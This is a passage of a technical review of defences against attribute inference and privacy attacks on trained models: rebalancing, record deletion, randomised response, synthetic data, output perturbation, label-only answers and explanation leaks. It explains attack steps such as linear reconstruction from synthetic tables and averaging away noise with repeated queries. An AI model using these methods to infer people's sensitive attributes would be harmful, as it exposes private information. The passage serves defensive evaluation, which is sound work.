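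1. Mark a person as exposed if their sensitive value is more common among similar people with the same label than in the data as a whole.
2. For each sensitive value, duplicate records from the smaller of the two sets, exposed or unexposed, until they are equally large.
3. Divide the result into five subsets, train a network on each, and average the five into a single model.
4. Repeat this with five different random divisions, and answer each query by a majority vote of the five resulting models or by picking one of them at random.

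On Census19, with a correlation of 0.4, the first step marked 35,023 of 50,000 people, or 70%. The same share fit the rule about marriage and income at this correlation, so the step probably marks much the same people. In the example of 1,000 men, duplicating the 300 exceptions until there are 700 would bring the correlation to zero without discarding anyone. But averaging and voting are model-side measures, so the results don't isolate the effect of rebalancing.

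| Accuracy | Census19 | Adult | Texas-100X |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOMIA, no defence | 69.8% | 70.6% | 70.4% |
| LOMIA, VESL with majority vote | 35.1% | 65.8% | 55.3% |
| Imputation, no model | 65.8% | 66.3% | 69.0% |
| Model's own task, no defence | 79.4% | 84.5% | 80.5% |
| Model's own task, VESL with majority vote | 76.4% | 79.1% | 76.1% |
| Model's own task, sensitive column deleted | 78.5% | 82.0% | 76.6% |

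The attack's 35.1% accuracy on Census19 is well below chance, so an attacker who reverses every guess is right 64.9% of the time. The researchers point this out and note that the reversed attack is still slightly worse than imputation. The defence therefore lowers an adaptive attacker's accuracy on Census19 by about five percentage points rather than 35, and the model loses three points of task accuracy. On Adult, the protection is also about five points, and the model loses slightly more accuracy. The benefit is clearest on Texas-100X, where the attack's accuracy falls by 15 points and the model's by about four.

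Deleting the sensitive column preserved more task accuracy than VESL on all three datasets. It also defeats CSMIA and LOMIA in their usual form, because a model with no input for marital status returns the same answer whichever value the attacker tries. Kabir, Sultana and colleagues reply that deleting the column is not always feasible, and that VESL lets the model keep using it. Where deletion is feasible, it looks like the better first step against these two attacks, though it is incomplete because other columns can act as proxies for the deleted one.

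### Removing the most exposed people

Deleting a few dozen exposed people would take much less work than rebalancing a whole dataset. Jayaraman and Evans tried this on Texas-100X. They ran the neuron attack on 10,000 of the 50,000 patients in the training data and deleted the Hispanic patients whom the attack identified but imputation missed. They then retrained the model and attacked it again.

Over five runs, they deleted the records of 38.6 patients on average, and 23.4 of those patients were still exposed afterwards. Another 10.8 patients became newly exposed. The number exposed fell from about 39 to 34, a difference no larger than the variation between runs. The attack's PPV for the 100 patients it flagged barely changed, going from 0.52 to 0.54 when the attacker held 500 outside records. On Census19, where the attack was aimed at identifying Asian people, 2.2 of the 3.0 people deleted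 per run stayed exposed.

The failure makes sense if the model learned a pattern from the whole population. About 28% of the 50,000 patients were Hispanic, so the 39 deleted patients were about 0.3% of that group. The network still learned from the remaining 99.7% which combinations of age, diagnosis, charges and other attributes go with Hispanic ethnicity.

The deletion may not be the reason that the 15 or so patients stopped being exposed. Retraining a network changes its internal values, which alone could push some people below the attack's threshold and others above it. The 11 newly exposed patients suggest that this happened. Retraining on the complete data and counting how many people stop being exposed would show how much of the improvement is due to chance.

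Repeating the procedure would not solve the problem, because it can't protect the people whose records it has already removed, and most of them remain exposed to attribute inference.

An experiment by Kabir, Sultana and colleagues shows that preventing attribute inference would require changing the training data about similar people. They picked 100 people at random from Census19 and, for each, altered the training data so that half of the similar people were married and half were single. They then trained a separate model on each altered dataset. CSMIA guessed the person's marital status correctly in 51 cases and LOMIA in 49, about as often as a coin toss. With the original training data, CSMIA was correct for 66% of everyone in the data and LOMIA for 70%.

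Most of the evidence these attacks use therefore seems to come from the records of similar people, not from the person's own record. But two people could differ in four categories, such as occupation, race, sex and state, and still count as similar. Balancing such a broad neighbourhood means editing many records to protect one person, which is much closer to BCorr than to deletion.

Deletion still helps against memorisation, and it prevents a membership inference attack from correctly identifying the person as part of the training data.

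### Flipping the sensitive attribute at random

Randomised response keeps every record but makes the sensitive attribute unreliable. The statistician Stanley Warner proposed the idea in 1965 for surveys with embarrassing questions. In a simple version for training data, the defender flips a two-valued attribute in each record with a fixed probability *p*, independently of everything else in the record. For example, a flip changes "married" to "single" or the reverse.

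The effect on the correlation is easy to calculate. Code "married" as +1 and "single" as −1, so that a flip multiplies the value by −1. On average, the randomised value is then

(1 − p) × true value + p × (−true value) = (1 − 2p) × true value.

If the two values are equally common, flipping leaves the attribute's spread unchanged, so its correlation with the label also shrinks by the factor 1 − 2*p*. If one value is more common, flipping makes their numbers more equal, which increases the spread, so the correlation falls somewhat further.

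Reducing 0.4 to 0.1 requires a factor of 0.25, and so *p* = 0.375. In the group of 1,000 men, the defender would falsify the marital status of about 375. The data would then show 275 of the 500 high earners as married (219 of the 350 who really are, plus 56 of the 150 who aren't) and 225 as single.

| The same 1,000 men | Original data | BCorr | Randomised response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records used for training | 1,000 | 666 | 1,000 |
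| Records with a false marital status | 0 | 0 | About 375 |
| High earners shown as married / single | 350 / 150 | 183 / 150 | 275 / 225 |
| Correlation in the training data | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Men about whom the marriage rule is right | 700 | 700 | 700 |

Training on the randomised data makes the model's income predictions less accurate because it learns to give marital status too little weight. Suppose a married man's other attributes put the odds of a high income at 1 to 2, and that these attributes are unrelated to marriage once income is known. In the true data, high earners are 7/3 times as likely to be married as low earners, which raises his probability of a high income from 33% to 54%, so the model would predict "high income". In the randomised data, the ratio is only 11/9, which raises his probability to just 38%, so the model predicts "low income". BCorr has the same effect because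 it leaves the same ratio.

Predictions don't change for people whose other attributes already determine the result, so the overall loss of accuracy depends on how often the sensitive attribute changes the prediction. The deletion test gives a rough idea of how large that loss can be. Without the sensitive column, the model lost about one percentage point of accuracy on Census19 and four on Texas-100X.

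Randomising also makes the link harder to learn from a small dataset. The random error in a measured correlation shrinks with the square root of the number of records, so a correlation a quarter as strong needs about 16 times as many records to stand out as clearly. This would be noticeable in a small clinic's dataset but may not be in a census bureau's.

Accuracy falls further if people also randomise their answers when they use the finished model. A model that predicted income from marital status alone would be right 70% of the time for people who enter their true status, but only 55% of the time for people who flip it with the same probability of 0.375.

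Someone who obtains the randomised table, or extracts a memorised record from the model, can't be sure that the marital status in it is correct. A married man is 5/3 times as likely as a single man to be recorded as married. This ratio limits how much the recorded value can reveal about him, whatever else the attacker knows. Randomising the values in this way is a form of local differential privacy, which protects each person's value before it enters the dataset. The strength of the protection is usually measured by ε, the natural logarithm of the ratio, which is about 0.51 here. Smaller values mean stronger protection.

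An attacker who knows that a man has a high income would already put the probability that he is married at 70%. The probability rises to 80% if the table shows him as married and falls to 58% if it shows him as single. The best guess is "married" in both cases, so even a perfectly memorised record doesn't make the attacker right more often. If *p* were below 0.3, the record would help, because "single" in the table would then outweigh the evidence from his income.

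The record still helps an attacker who wants a short list. Naming only the high earners listed as married gives a PPV of 0.80, against 0.70 for naming all high earners. To remove this advantage too, the defender would have to flip the attribute with a probability of 0.5, which turns the column into pure noise and harms the model as much as deleting it.

Warner's method lets a researcher estimate a population trend without trusting any single answer, and an attacker can do the same. Someone who knows *p* can divide the observed correlation of 0.1 by 0.25 to recover the original 0.4. CSMIA doesn't need that correction. More high earners still appear in the randomised records as married than as single, so a model trained on enough of these records still tends to give "married" the higher probability of a high income. An attack that follows this trend still guesses correctly for 700 of the 1,000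 men, including most of those whose own records are false.

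## Training on synthetic records

A more thorough defence than randomised response, which falsifies one column of a real table, is to replace every record. The defender fits a generator, a statistical model of the whole table, to the real data. The defender then draws artificial records from the generator and trains the target model on those alone. The defender releases the target model but keeps the generator and both tables private. Because the target model never trains on a real record, it can memorise a real person's attributes only if the generator has copied them into the artificial data.

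### Building a table one column at a time

Slokom, de Wolf and Larson (2022), in *When Machine Learning Models Leak*, used a generator made of decision trees, called CART (classification and regression trees). It breaks the joint distribution of the columns into a chain of simpler ones:

f(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = f(x₁) × f(x₂ | x₁) × … × f(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

In practice, the software builds the artificial table as follows:

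1. Choose an order for the columns, such as income, then marital status, then occupation.
2. Fill the first column by drawing values at random from the real one.
3. Grow a decision tree on the real data that predicts the second column from the first. The tree sorts the real records into groups called leaves.
4. Send each artificial record down the tree, and give it the value of a real record picked at random from the leaf where it lands.
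5. Repeat for each remaining column, using all the earlier columns as inputs.

In the earlier example of 1,000 men, 350 of the 500 high earners and 150 of the 500 low earners are married. The tree for marital status puts high earners in one leaf and low earners in another, so an artificial high earner has a 70% chance of being married and an artificial low earner has a 30% chance. The correlation between marriage and income is still about 0.4 in the artificial data, even though no artificial man corresponds to a real one.

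The order of the columns affects how well the artificial table matches the real one. A stopping rule sets the minimum number of real records in each leaf. If a leaf held only one person's record, every artificial record that landed there would copy that person's value. Larger leaves therefore give more protection but blur the finer patterns.

### Predicting who will move house

Slokom and colleagues tested this defence on a model that predicts whether a person in the Netherlands will move house within two years. A statistics office could use such a model in place of a survey question, and might want to publish it so that outsiders can check it. The model was a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on register data from 2013 and tested it on data from 2015.

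Training the model on CART records instead of the real data reduced its performance only slightly. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random mover above a random non-mover, fell from 0.753 to 0.728, and its F1 score, which balances missed movers against false alarms, stayed at 0.595.

The attacker tries to infer each target's gender, age group and income band. They know the target's other attributes, whether the target moved, and how common each value is in the training data. The attack uses only the first rule of CSMIA, which covers people for whom just one value gives the right prediction. For everyone else, the attacker guesses at random in proportion to the published frequencies.

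The researchers attacked three groups of 2,904 people. The table shows how many people the first rule produced a gender for and how many of those answers were right.

| People attacked | Model trained on real data | Model trained on CART data |
|---|---|---|
| In the training data, attacker has their 2013 attributes | 92 of 92 right | 35 of 79 right |
| In the training data, attacker has their 2015 attributes | 42 of 86 right | 35 of 59 right |
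| Newcomers who were not in the training data | 148 of 281 right | 59 of 124 right |

The model trained on real data had memorised some people's records. The rule was right every time when the attacker held exactly the attributes used in training, but did no better than chance with the same people's attributes from two years later. The rule was also right far more often with real training data than with CART data for both age (37 of 38 cases versus 7 of 17) and income (37 of 37 versus 6 of 27).

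An average would hide most of this leak because the 92 people are only 3% of the group. The attack's overall score for gender was 0.516, against 0.498 for guessing from the frequencies alone. Based on such averages, Slokom and colleagues call the benefit of synthetic data very small. But the PPV, which matters more to an attacker who wants a short, reliable list, fell from 100% to 44%.

The rule was correct for 53% of the newcomers, so gender seems to have almost no link to moving house that an attacker could exploit. In the Adult census data, by contrast, the attacks worked as well on people outside the training data as on those in it. The house-moving study therefore shows that CART can remove memorisation, but not what happens to a strong population link.

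### Adding privacy techniques to the synthetic data

*Exploring Privacy-Preserving Techniques on Synthetic Data* (2023), a follow-up by the same researchers, tried a stronger attack and altered the CART records before training. One method, swapping, randomly exchanges a sensitive column's values between records. Another, post-randomisation (PRAM), changes each value with fixed probabilities, extending randomised response to attributes with more than two values.

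The stronger attack, from Fredrikson's group, also uses the model's confusion matrix, a table of how often the model gives each answer for each true label. For each candidate value, the attacker multiplies the value's frequency by the chance of the model's answer given the true label, then picks the value with the largest product. The scores below are precision (also called PPV) for people in the training data whose 2013 attributes the attacker knows.

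| Training data | Movers found, out of 13,225 | Gender | Age | Income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 2,548 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| CART | 2,597 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| CART with swapping | 2,394 | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| CART with PRAM | 2,587 | 0.48 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| No model, frequencies only | – | 0.50 | 0.12 | 0.20 |

CART alone removed most of the leak, except for income, where the attack scored 0.35 against 0.20 for guessing from frequencies. Adding either swapping or PRAM brought the income score below that baseline. Because an attacker can always guess from the frequencies instead, the extra protection amounts to at most about 0.15, even though swapping lowered the score by 0.27. When the attacker had people's 2015 attributes, swapping raised the income score slightly, from 0.28 to 0.31, while PRAM lowered it to 0.12.

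CSMIA revealed gender from the model trained on real data, although Slokom and colleagues conclude that it leaked least. They base this on its precision of 0.32 for gender, but gender has two values in these records, so an attacker who reverses every guess reaches 0.68. On the CART-trained model the reversed attack scores 0.51, so synthesis removed this leak too.

Swapping probably did little harm to the model because gender, age and income contribute little to this prediction. Moving all of a column's values to random records turns the column into noise, so deleting the three columns might have worked as well, but the researchers did not test this. Other variants made the model much worse at identifying movers. When the researchers swapped the three attributes together among people with the same label, the model identified only 191 movers. A model trained on data from CTGAN, a neural-network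 generator, identified 70, and one trained on data from a differentially private version of CTGAN predicted that nobody would move.

The follow-up also reports that about 8% of people remained exposed on age or income after these defences. Almost everyone in the data has a unique combination of other attributes, so this measure mostly records whether the attacker guessed correctly. As a baseline, guessing from how often each value occurs would be right for about 12% of people on age and 20% on income.

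Training on synthetic data does not always prevent memorisation. *Does Training with Synthetic Data Truly Protect Privacy?* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) reports membership inference attacks on image classifiers trained on synthetic images. One method builds a small set of images by adjusting them until they statistically resemble the private data. When the method started from private images, the attack identified 18% of the most exposed training images at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Starting from random noise reduced this to 0.24%, but also lowered the classifier's accuracy from 84% to 73%. Almost none of the methods tested protected people better than ordinary differentially private training.

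### Releasing the records themselves

Publishing the synthetic table reveals much more than publishing a model. An attacker with only a house-moving model has to infer gender from its predictions about moving, while one with the table can train a new model to predict gender, or any other column, directly. *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) also considers attackers who can query the generator or inspect its parameters, so a defender should not release the generator either.

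Some generators make each artificial record by blending a few similar real ones. *Neighborhood Watch* tested whether the output of three such generators predicted real people's attributes better than other real records from the same population did. SMOTE's output did so for almost every column in every dataset. Avatar was slightly safer, and only Simulant's output did worse than the other real records on most columns.

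An attack can also succeed when no artificial record resembles the target. Annamalai, Gadotti and Rocher (2023), in *A Linear Reconstruction Approach for Attribute Inference Attacks against Synthetic Data*, exploit the fact that a useful synthetic table reproduces many statistics of the real one accurately. Their attacker knows every attribute except the secret one for everybody in the real data, and proceeds as follows:

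1. Pick a combination of two known values, such as "employed" and "graduate", and find the share of matching synthetic records that have the secret value.
2. Multiply this share by the number of real people with the same combination, to estimate how many of them have the secret value.
3. Repeat for thousands of combinations.
4. Use linear programming to find a number between 0 and 1 for each real person, so that the totals fit all these estimates as closely as possible, and round it to get a guess.

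Suppose that Anna, Ben and Carl are the only employed graduates in the real data, and Ben and Carl are the only graduates who rent. If two thirds of the synthetic employed graduates have the secret value, about two of the three real people should have it. If half of the synthetic graduates who rent have it, one of Ben and Carl should have it, so the other person with the value must be Anna.

To measure only what leaks about the individual, the researchers replaced the target's secret value with the result of a coin toss before running the generator. Population trends cannot predict that result, so an attacker without the synthetic data is right 50% of the time.

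The attack was much more accurate when more synthetic records were released. The researchers fitted a generator called RAP, which adjusts artificial records until their statistics match the real ones, to samples of 1,000 real records. With a million synthetic records, the attack was right 87.4% of the time on US census data and 94.8% on records of fire-service calls. With 1,000, its accuracy was 15 percentage points lower on the census data and 22 points lower on the fire-service data, and with 100 it was about 55% on both. Larger releases had less sampling error in their statistics, which made them more useful but also helped the attack. Testing the attack on a small synthetic sample can therefore badly understate the risk of publishing a large one.

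No generator without differential privacy kept both the average error in the table's statistics below 20% and the best attack's accuracy below 60%. A differentially private version of RAP with ε = 10 cut the linear attack's accuracy on the census data by 38 percentage points, to about chance, but made the statistics less accurate.

These results assume an unusually well-informed attacker. Annamalai and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that agencies sometimes release the same survey twice, once as real records without the most sensitive columns and once as synthetic data. The attack also needs access to the synthetic table, so it does not show that a model trained on a million private synthetic records would leak as much.

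### What the generator removes and what it keeps

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited teams to reconstruct the attributes of targeted people from synthetic samples in its *Understanding Data Deidentification* challenge, held between March and June 2025. Golob, Pentyala and De Cock won, and the challenge led to a broader comparison. Their *SoK* on synthetic tables tests 14 attacks against 13 ways of protecting a table.

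They weight each correct guess by how rare the value is, which gives the same result as balanced accuracy. The first column below shows the result of the best attack on Adult when the attacker knows six demographic facts and must infer nine other attributes. The other two columns average three attacks on a smaller sample in which only income is missing.

| Released table | Nine attributes, best attack | Income, people in the data | Income, outsiders |
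|---|---|---|---|
| No attack, always guess the most common value | 10.5% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Real records, with rare combinations deleted | 55.7% | 92.8% | 72.8% |
| TabDDPM, a diffusion model | 40.4% | 86.4% | 72.9% |
| CART | 31.1% | 73.7% | 72.1% |
| MST, differentially private, ε = 1 | 24.2% | 54.9% | 54.7% |

With CART, the attacks did almost as well on people whose records the generator had used as on other people. The gap was 1.6 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Like the house-moving study, this indicates that little of an individual's own record carries over into the synthetic data. TabDDPM's output is also fully artificial, but its gap was 13.5 points, and it exposed the most unusual tenth of people 3.4 times as much as everyone else.

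But CART kept the links between columns, so the attacks still inferred income with 72% balanced accuracy for outsiders. The differentially private method protected much better at ε = 1, partly because its noise and simpler model weakened those links as well as hiding individuals. Across the six differentially private generators tested, raising ε from 0.1 to 10 helped the attacks by 6 to 11 points, but raising it from 10 to 1,000 added at most about 3, because by then the limit was how much structure each generator could represent.

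In this comparison, an ordinary neural network trained on the released table beat the linear attack in seven of eight tests on attributes with two values. Those tests left the population link in place, and an ordinary classifier exploits that link well. Annamalai and colleagues had removed the link for their targets.

Any model trained on the synthetic table learns the same link. In the example of 1,000 men, CSMIA would correctly guess the marital status of about 700 of the real men, whether the model was trained on CART records or on the men's own records.

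## Softening, perturbing or withholding predictions

Even when a model has learned the link between marriage and income, its operator can change the outputs users see. These defences need no retraining, and most preserve the top label (the class with the highest score), but they have other drawbacks for users.

| Defence | What users lose | What stays intact |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding scores | Small differences between people | Top label, rough probability |
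| Raising the temperature | Calibration | Top label and, with two classes, the ranking of people |
| Adding noise | Calibration, reliable ranking | Top label, if the operator stops the noise from changing it |
| Returning labels only | All probabilities, and so any ranking | Top label |
| Withholding explanations | The reasons for a prediction | Label and score |

Calibration means that scores match real frequencies. If a calibrated model gives 100 people a score of 0.8 for a high income, about 80 of them have a high income. The table runs roughly from the weakest defence to the strongest, but explanations leak information separately from predictions, so an operator may need to withhold explanations as well as protect the scores.

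CSMIA is a good first test of these defences. When "married" and "single" produce the same label, the attack compares two confidence scores, such as the accountant's 0.81 and 0.64. A defence changes the guess only if it hides or reverses the order of these scores.

### Rounding and softening scores

*One Parameter Defense* (Ye, Shen and colleagues, 2022) describes rounding and temperature as early defences against membership inference. Against CSMIA, rounding protects only people whose two scores are close. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.83 and 0.78 both become 0.8, so the attacker must guess without the model's help. The accountant's scores become 0.8 and 0.6, so the attacker still guesses "married".

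Even close scores can still differ after rounding, as when 0.86 and 0.81 become 0.9 and 0.8. If scores are equally likely to fall anywhere, a gap *g* smaller than the rounding step *s* disappears with probability 1 − *g*/*s*, so rounding to one decimal place hides a gap of 0.05 only half the time. It never hides a gap wider than 0.1, so it doesn't protect the people with the widest gaps, whom the group-targeting attack selects.

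An attacker can also break a tie between rounded scores by changing another attribute. Suppose a person's score for a high income rounds to 0.8 whether the query says "married" or "single", and longer working hours raise the score. The attacker increases the hours in each query until the rounded score becomes 0.9. If that happens at 48 hours for "married" and at 53 for "single", the hidden score for "married" was probably higher.

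Another early measure is to return scores only for the few likeliest classes. This doesn't affect CSMIA, which uses only the top score.

Raising the temperature makes every score less extreme. With two classes, the operator converts a score *p* to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), divides by the temperature *T*, and converts the result back to a probability. At *T* = 5, the accountant's 0.81 becomes 0.57 and 0.64 becomes 0.53. The gap shrinks from 0.17 to 0.04, but the order of the scores stays the same, so CSMIA makes the same guess at any temperature.

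With three or more classes, temperature can reverse which of two queries has the higher top score. For example, if one query has scores of 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 and another has 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03, their top scores at *T* = 2 are 0.41 and 0.45. An attacker who sees all the scores and knows *T* can undo this by raising each score to the power *T* and rescaling the results to add up to 1.

Rounding after softening hides more than either does alone. At *T* = 10, the accountant's scores become 0.54 and 0.51, which both round to 0.5. But every original probability between about 12% and 88% also ends up at 0.5, so users learn little more than the label.

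### Adding noise

Random noise can reverse the order of two scores, but if the noise is drawn anew for each answer, an attacker can remove it by repeating each query and averaging the answers. If the operator adds independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every answer, the difference between two averages of *n* answers has a standard deviation of 0.1 × √(2/*n*). The table shows how often the noise would reverse CSMIA's guess.

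| Queries per attribute value | Scores 0.05 apart | Scores 0.17 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 11% |
| 10 | 13% | Less than 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.02% | Practically never |

The operator can prevent this by fixing the noise for each input, for example by calculating it from the record and a secret key. Repeating a query then returns the same answer. The attacker can still query slightly different records, such as the same accountant aged 45 or 47, and average the answers. A limit on queries makes averaging harder, but the basic attack needs only one query per attribute value. The *SoK* on explanation attacks notes that an attacker can also spread queries over several accounts.

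Ye and colleagues designed a more formal version. Their defence uses a differentially private mechanism to alter all the scores in an answer while keeping their order, which users need, so the top label never changes. A setting called the privacy budget controls how much the scores change. The defence may still change the order of scores between two answers, which CSMIA relies on. It could therefore protect people from CSMIA, but Ye and colleagues designed and tested it against membership inference and image reconstruction.

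The protection can remove most of the information in the scores. In *Defending Against Neural Network Model Inversion Attacks via Data Poisoning*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) tested the defence on a classifier for five handwritten digits. It cut the share of reconstructed images that showed the right digit from about 95% to 21%, which is close to chance. But it also moved the confidence scores by an average distance of 0.99, out of a possible 1.41.

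### Noise that spoils the attacker's training

Zhou and colleagues proposed a defence that changes the scores much less. It targets attackers who query a model with their own images, collect the confidence scores and train a second network to turn scores back into images. Data poisoning normally means corrupting a model's training data to damage it. Here the defender poisons the attacker's data:

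1. Train a stand-in for the attacker's network.
2. Calculate which changes to its weights would make it worse at reconstructing the private images.
3. Adjust the returned scores slightly, so that training on them pushes the weights in that direction.
4. Keep the highest score in the same position, so that the label doesn't change.

The researchers tested the defence on a model that recognises 100 people's faces. Without it, a classifier matched 32.32% of the reconstructed faces to the right person. The defence reduced this to 5.08%, while the face-recognition model's accuracy stayed at 94.82% and its scores changed by 0.003 on average. Calculating the noise took about 10 milliseconds per query. Another defence, which required retraining, left the match rate at 25.64% and lowered the model's accuracy to 93.94%.

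The protection depends on how well the stand-in matches the attacker's network. When the attacker used six processing blocks instead of the stand-in's five, the attack's success rate recovered to 20.46%. On handwritten digits, an attack using a diffusion model, which builds images by gradually removing noise, still succeeded 68.62% of the time with the defence, against 79.32% without it. Zhou and colleagues also tested attackers who knew about the defence and added noise to the scores or rescaled them, but both changes made the reconstructions worse. Such an attacker would do better to try several network designs.

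Zhou and colleagues suggest that the same strategy could work against attribute inference, but they tested it only against image reconstruction. The strategy seems unlikely to stop the attacks in this report. CSMIA doesn't train a network, so there is nothing to poison, and a change of 0.003 would rarely reverse the order of two scores. LOMIA does train a second model, but on labels, which the defence deliberately preserves.

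### Returning labels only

Without confidence scores, CSMIA works only for people whose predicted label changes with the sensitive attribute. LOMIA learns a pattern from those people and applies it to everyone else, so it still works without scores.

The labels still reveal the population link because they change when a score gap crosses the decision threshold. If someone's score for a high income is 0.58 when listed as "married" and 0.41 when listed as "single", the label changes from high to low. In a large dataset, many people are close enough to the threshold for this to happen.

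Mehnaz and colleagues counted the people for whom exactly one attribute value gave the right label. Besides the decision tree on Adult, they tested these models:

| Model and sensitive attribute | People with one matching value | Share for whom that value was true |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, neural network, marital status | 9,960 of 35,222 | 75% |
| Social survey, decision tree, X-rated films | 2,387 of 15,235 | 65% |
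| Social survey, neural network, X-rated films | 1,011 of 15,235 | 56% |
| Steak survey, decision tree, alcohol | 49 of 331 | 98% |
| Steak survey, decision tree, age group | 75 of 331 | 96% |

The social survey results are weak, since answering "no" for everyone would be right about 80% of the time. The steak survey results are more worrying. The model predicts how people like their steak cooked, yet its labels revealed the age group of 72 of 75 people. The most common of the four age groups contained only 28% of respondents. The decision tree had probably memorised many of the people in its training data because there were so few of them. So returning only labels doesn't reliably hide memorisation either.

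An operator can also falsify some of the labels a model predicts. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Inference Attack Models for Deep Learning on Medical Data*, applied randomised response to the predictions of models for heart and cardiovascular disease. The attacker tried to infer attributes such as smoking, alcohol use and sex. Flipping more labels made the attacks less accurate, and the paper reports only a slight loss of accuracy for the models.

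That loss can fall more heavily on ordinary users than on attackers. If a two-class model is right 75% of the time and the operator flips a fifth of its answers at random, a user who asks once gets the right answer only 65% of the time. If the operator decides each flip independently, an attacker can repeat a query nine times and take the majority answer, which will differ from the model's real answer only 2% of the time.

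### Making the label less sensitive to the attribute

The defence in *Robust Privacy*, released in January 2026, makes the label itself less likely to change. It adapts certified robustness, a way of proving that small changes to an input can't change a model's answer. For each query, the operator takes these steps:

1. Make *N* copies of the record and add random noise with standard deviation σ to each.
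2. Run the existing model on every copy.
3. Return the label that most of the copies receive.

For a two-class model, if at least a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would receive the top label, the answer is the same for every record within a distance

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

of the real one. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The operator estimates *p* cautiously from the *N* copies, with a 1% chance of error in these tests. From the label alone, an attacker trying to distinguish the real record from any one neighbour within that distance would be right at most 50.5% of the time.

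The researchers tested the defence on 100,000 medical insurance records, with a model that flags high-risk patients. The attacker knows everything about a flagged patient except age, and searches from age 60 for the lowest age at which the model would still flag them. Every age from that one to 60 remains possible. The results below use 5,000 noisy copies per query.

| Noise, σ | Median range of possible ages | Model accuracy |
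|---|---|---|
| No defence | 23.50 years | 100% |
| 0.6 | 27.73 years | 92.86% |
| 1.0 | 29.96 years | 84.21% |

The strongest setting added about six and a half years of uncertainty and reduced accuracy by almost 16 percentage points. The researchers note that stopping the search at 60 understates the protection. But the undefended model's perfect accuracy suggests that the risk flag follows a fixed formula, so the trade-off may differ for real medical outcomes. The range also doesn't account for which ages are most likely, which an attacker could estimate from other data.

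More computation improved both privacy and accuracy. With 1,000 copies, the strongest setting gave a range of 28.37 years and an accuracy of 81.95%, both worse than with 5,000. The better result therefore requires thousands of model runs per query.

A two-valued attribute is harder to protect than age because the attacker only needs to distinguish two values. Suppose half the people are married and the operator rescales the column to a standard deviation of 1. "Married" and "single" are then 2 units apart. At σ = 1, the guarantee covers both values only if about 97.7% of the noisy copies receive the same label. People near the decision threshold, from whom LOMIA learns, won't meet that condition. The defence may leave LOMIA fewer clear cases, but the researchers did not test whether it stops the attack.

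The results were stronger against face reconstruction. With 100 copies per query and σ = 0.05, the attack's success fell from 73% to 21%, while the model kept 98.4% accuracy. Randomly replacing labels left the attack's success at 71% and the model's accuracy at 95.4%. Differentially private training reduced the attack's success to 17%, but it lowered accuracy to 61.7%, and the noise was still too weak for a meaningful formal guarantee. The evaluation used the attack's recommended settings, so an adaptive attacker who tried larger changes to each image might do better.

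### What explanations reveal

An explanation can reveal the sensitive attribute without any comparison between scores. Many services use Shapley values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each input. For a simple linear model with independent inputs, an input's contribution is

weight × (person's value − average value).

Suppose the model codes "married" as 1 and "single" as 0, half the people are married, and the weight is 0.4. Marital status then contributes +0.2 for a married person and −0.2 for a single one. Anyone who sees the explanation and knows the coding can tell from the sign whether the person is married. The *SoK* on explanation attacks reports that Toma and Kikuchi recovered private inputs exactly from the Shapley values of a linear regression.

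More complex models don't allow such a simple calculation, but an attacker can train a classifier to recognise the pattern. *Inferring Sensitive Attributes from Model Explanations* (Duddu and Boutet, 2022) found that an attack could succeed using only the part of the explanation that concerned the sensitive attribute, and that adding the model's predictions did not improve it.

This leak doesn't depend on the person being in the training data. The *SoK* describes an attack by Luo and colleagues that reconstructed private inputs from Shapley reports produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM services. The attacker first learned from explanations of their own queries, then used another customer's report. Defences against memorisation don't address this, because the report describes the record the customer has just submitted.

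Protecting a model's confidence scores doesn't protect its explanations. MemGuard, a defence against membership inference, adds carefully chosen noise to the scores. The *SoK* reports that when Liu and colleagues attacked a MemGuard-protected model through its explanations, the attack still ranked a random member above a random non-member 87% to 89% of the time.

In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) compared defences that change the training data, the training process or the explanations. They attacked four kinds of explanation on four datasets, each with two sensitive attributes.

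| Defence | Number of attacks | Share in which the defence helped | Change in model accuracy on Adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on synthetic data | 96 | 48% | Down 0.9 to 8.3 points |
| Differentially private training | 128 | 44% | Down 8.4 to 10.9 points |
| Adding noise to explanations | 128 | 93% | None |

Noise reduced the attack's success by up to 49.47%, often bringing it close to random guessing. The other two defences helped in fewer than half the tests and made some attacks more successful. This fits how the attack works, because a model trained on synthetic or noisy data still has to use the person's real attributes to make a prediction, and its explanation reflects how it used them.

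Allana and colleagues report that the noise did little harm to the explanations' faithfulness, a measure of how well they match the model's behaviour. This is surprising, because noise strong enough to hide whether sex raised or lowered a score should also make the explanation less useful to someone who wants to know that. Their measures may not detect this loss. An attacker who can request fresh noisy explanations for the same record can also average them to reduce the noise, as with scores.

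Withholding explanations is safer but has gaps of its own. The *SoK* reviews 25 studies and identifies five ways in which attackers obtain explanations:

- The service returns them with its predictions.
- The attacker builds them from the predictions, often by training an imitation of the model.
- Someone leaks or shares another person's report.
- The attacker has privileged access to the model or its training.
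- The operator publishes a simplified model that explains the original.

Turning off explanations for users blocks an attacker's most direct route, but the attacker can still build explanations from predictions. Old reports also remain sensitive, so an operator should restrict access to them and delete them when nobody needs them. Without explanations, users can't see the reasons for a decision, which matters most to people who want to challenge a refused loan or a medical risk score.

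### When the attacker has the model

As with the published warfarin formulas, an attacker who has the model's weights can run the model without any output defence, or use the neuron attack. This applies to Robust Privacy too, because it adds a vote on top of the original model.

Keeping the weights secret may not be enough, because an attacker can train a copy on the model's answers. The *SoK* describes an attack by Aïvodji and colleagues that used 1,000 queries to copy a model trained on the Adult dataset. The copy agreed with the original about 93% of the time. The attack used counterfactual explanations, each of which shows a similar record that would receive a different prediction. *Robust Privacy* tested copying on an image classifier and found that the copy's accuracy tended to follow the protected model's. The paper therefore treats copying as outside the defence's scope and suggests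 limiting queries.

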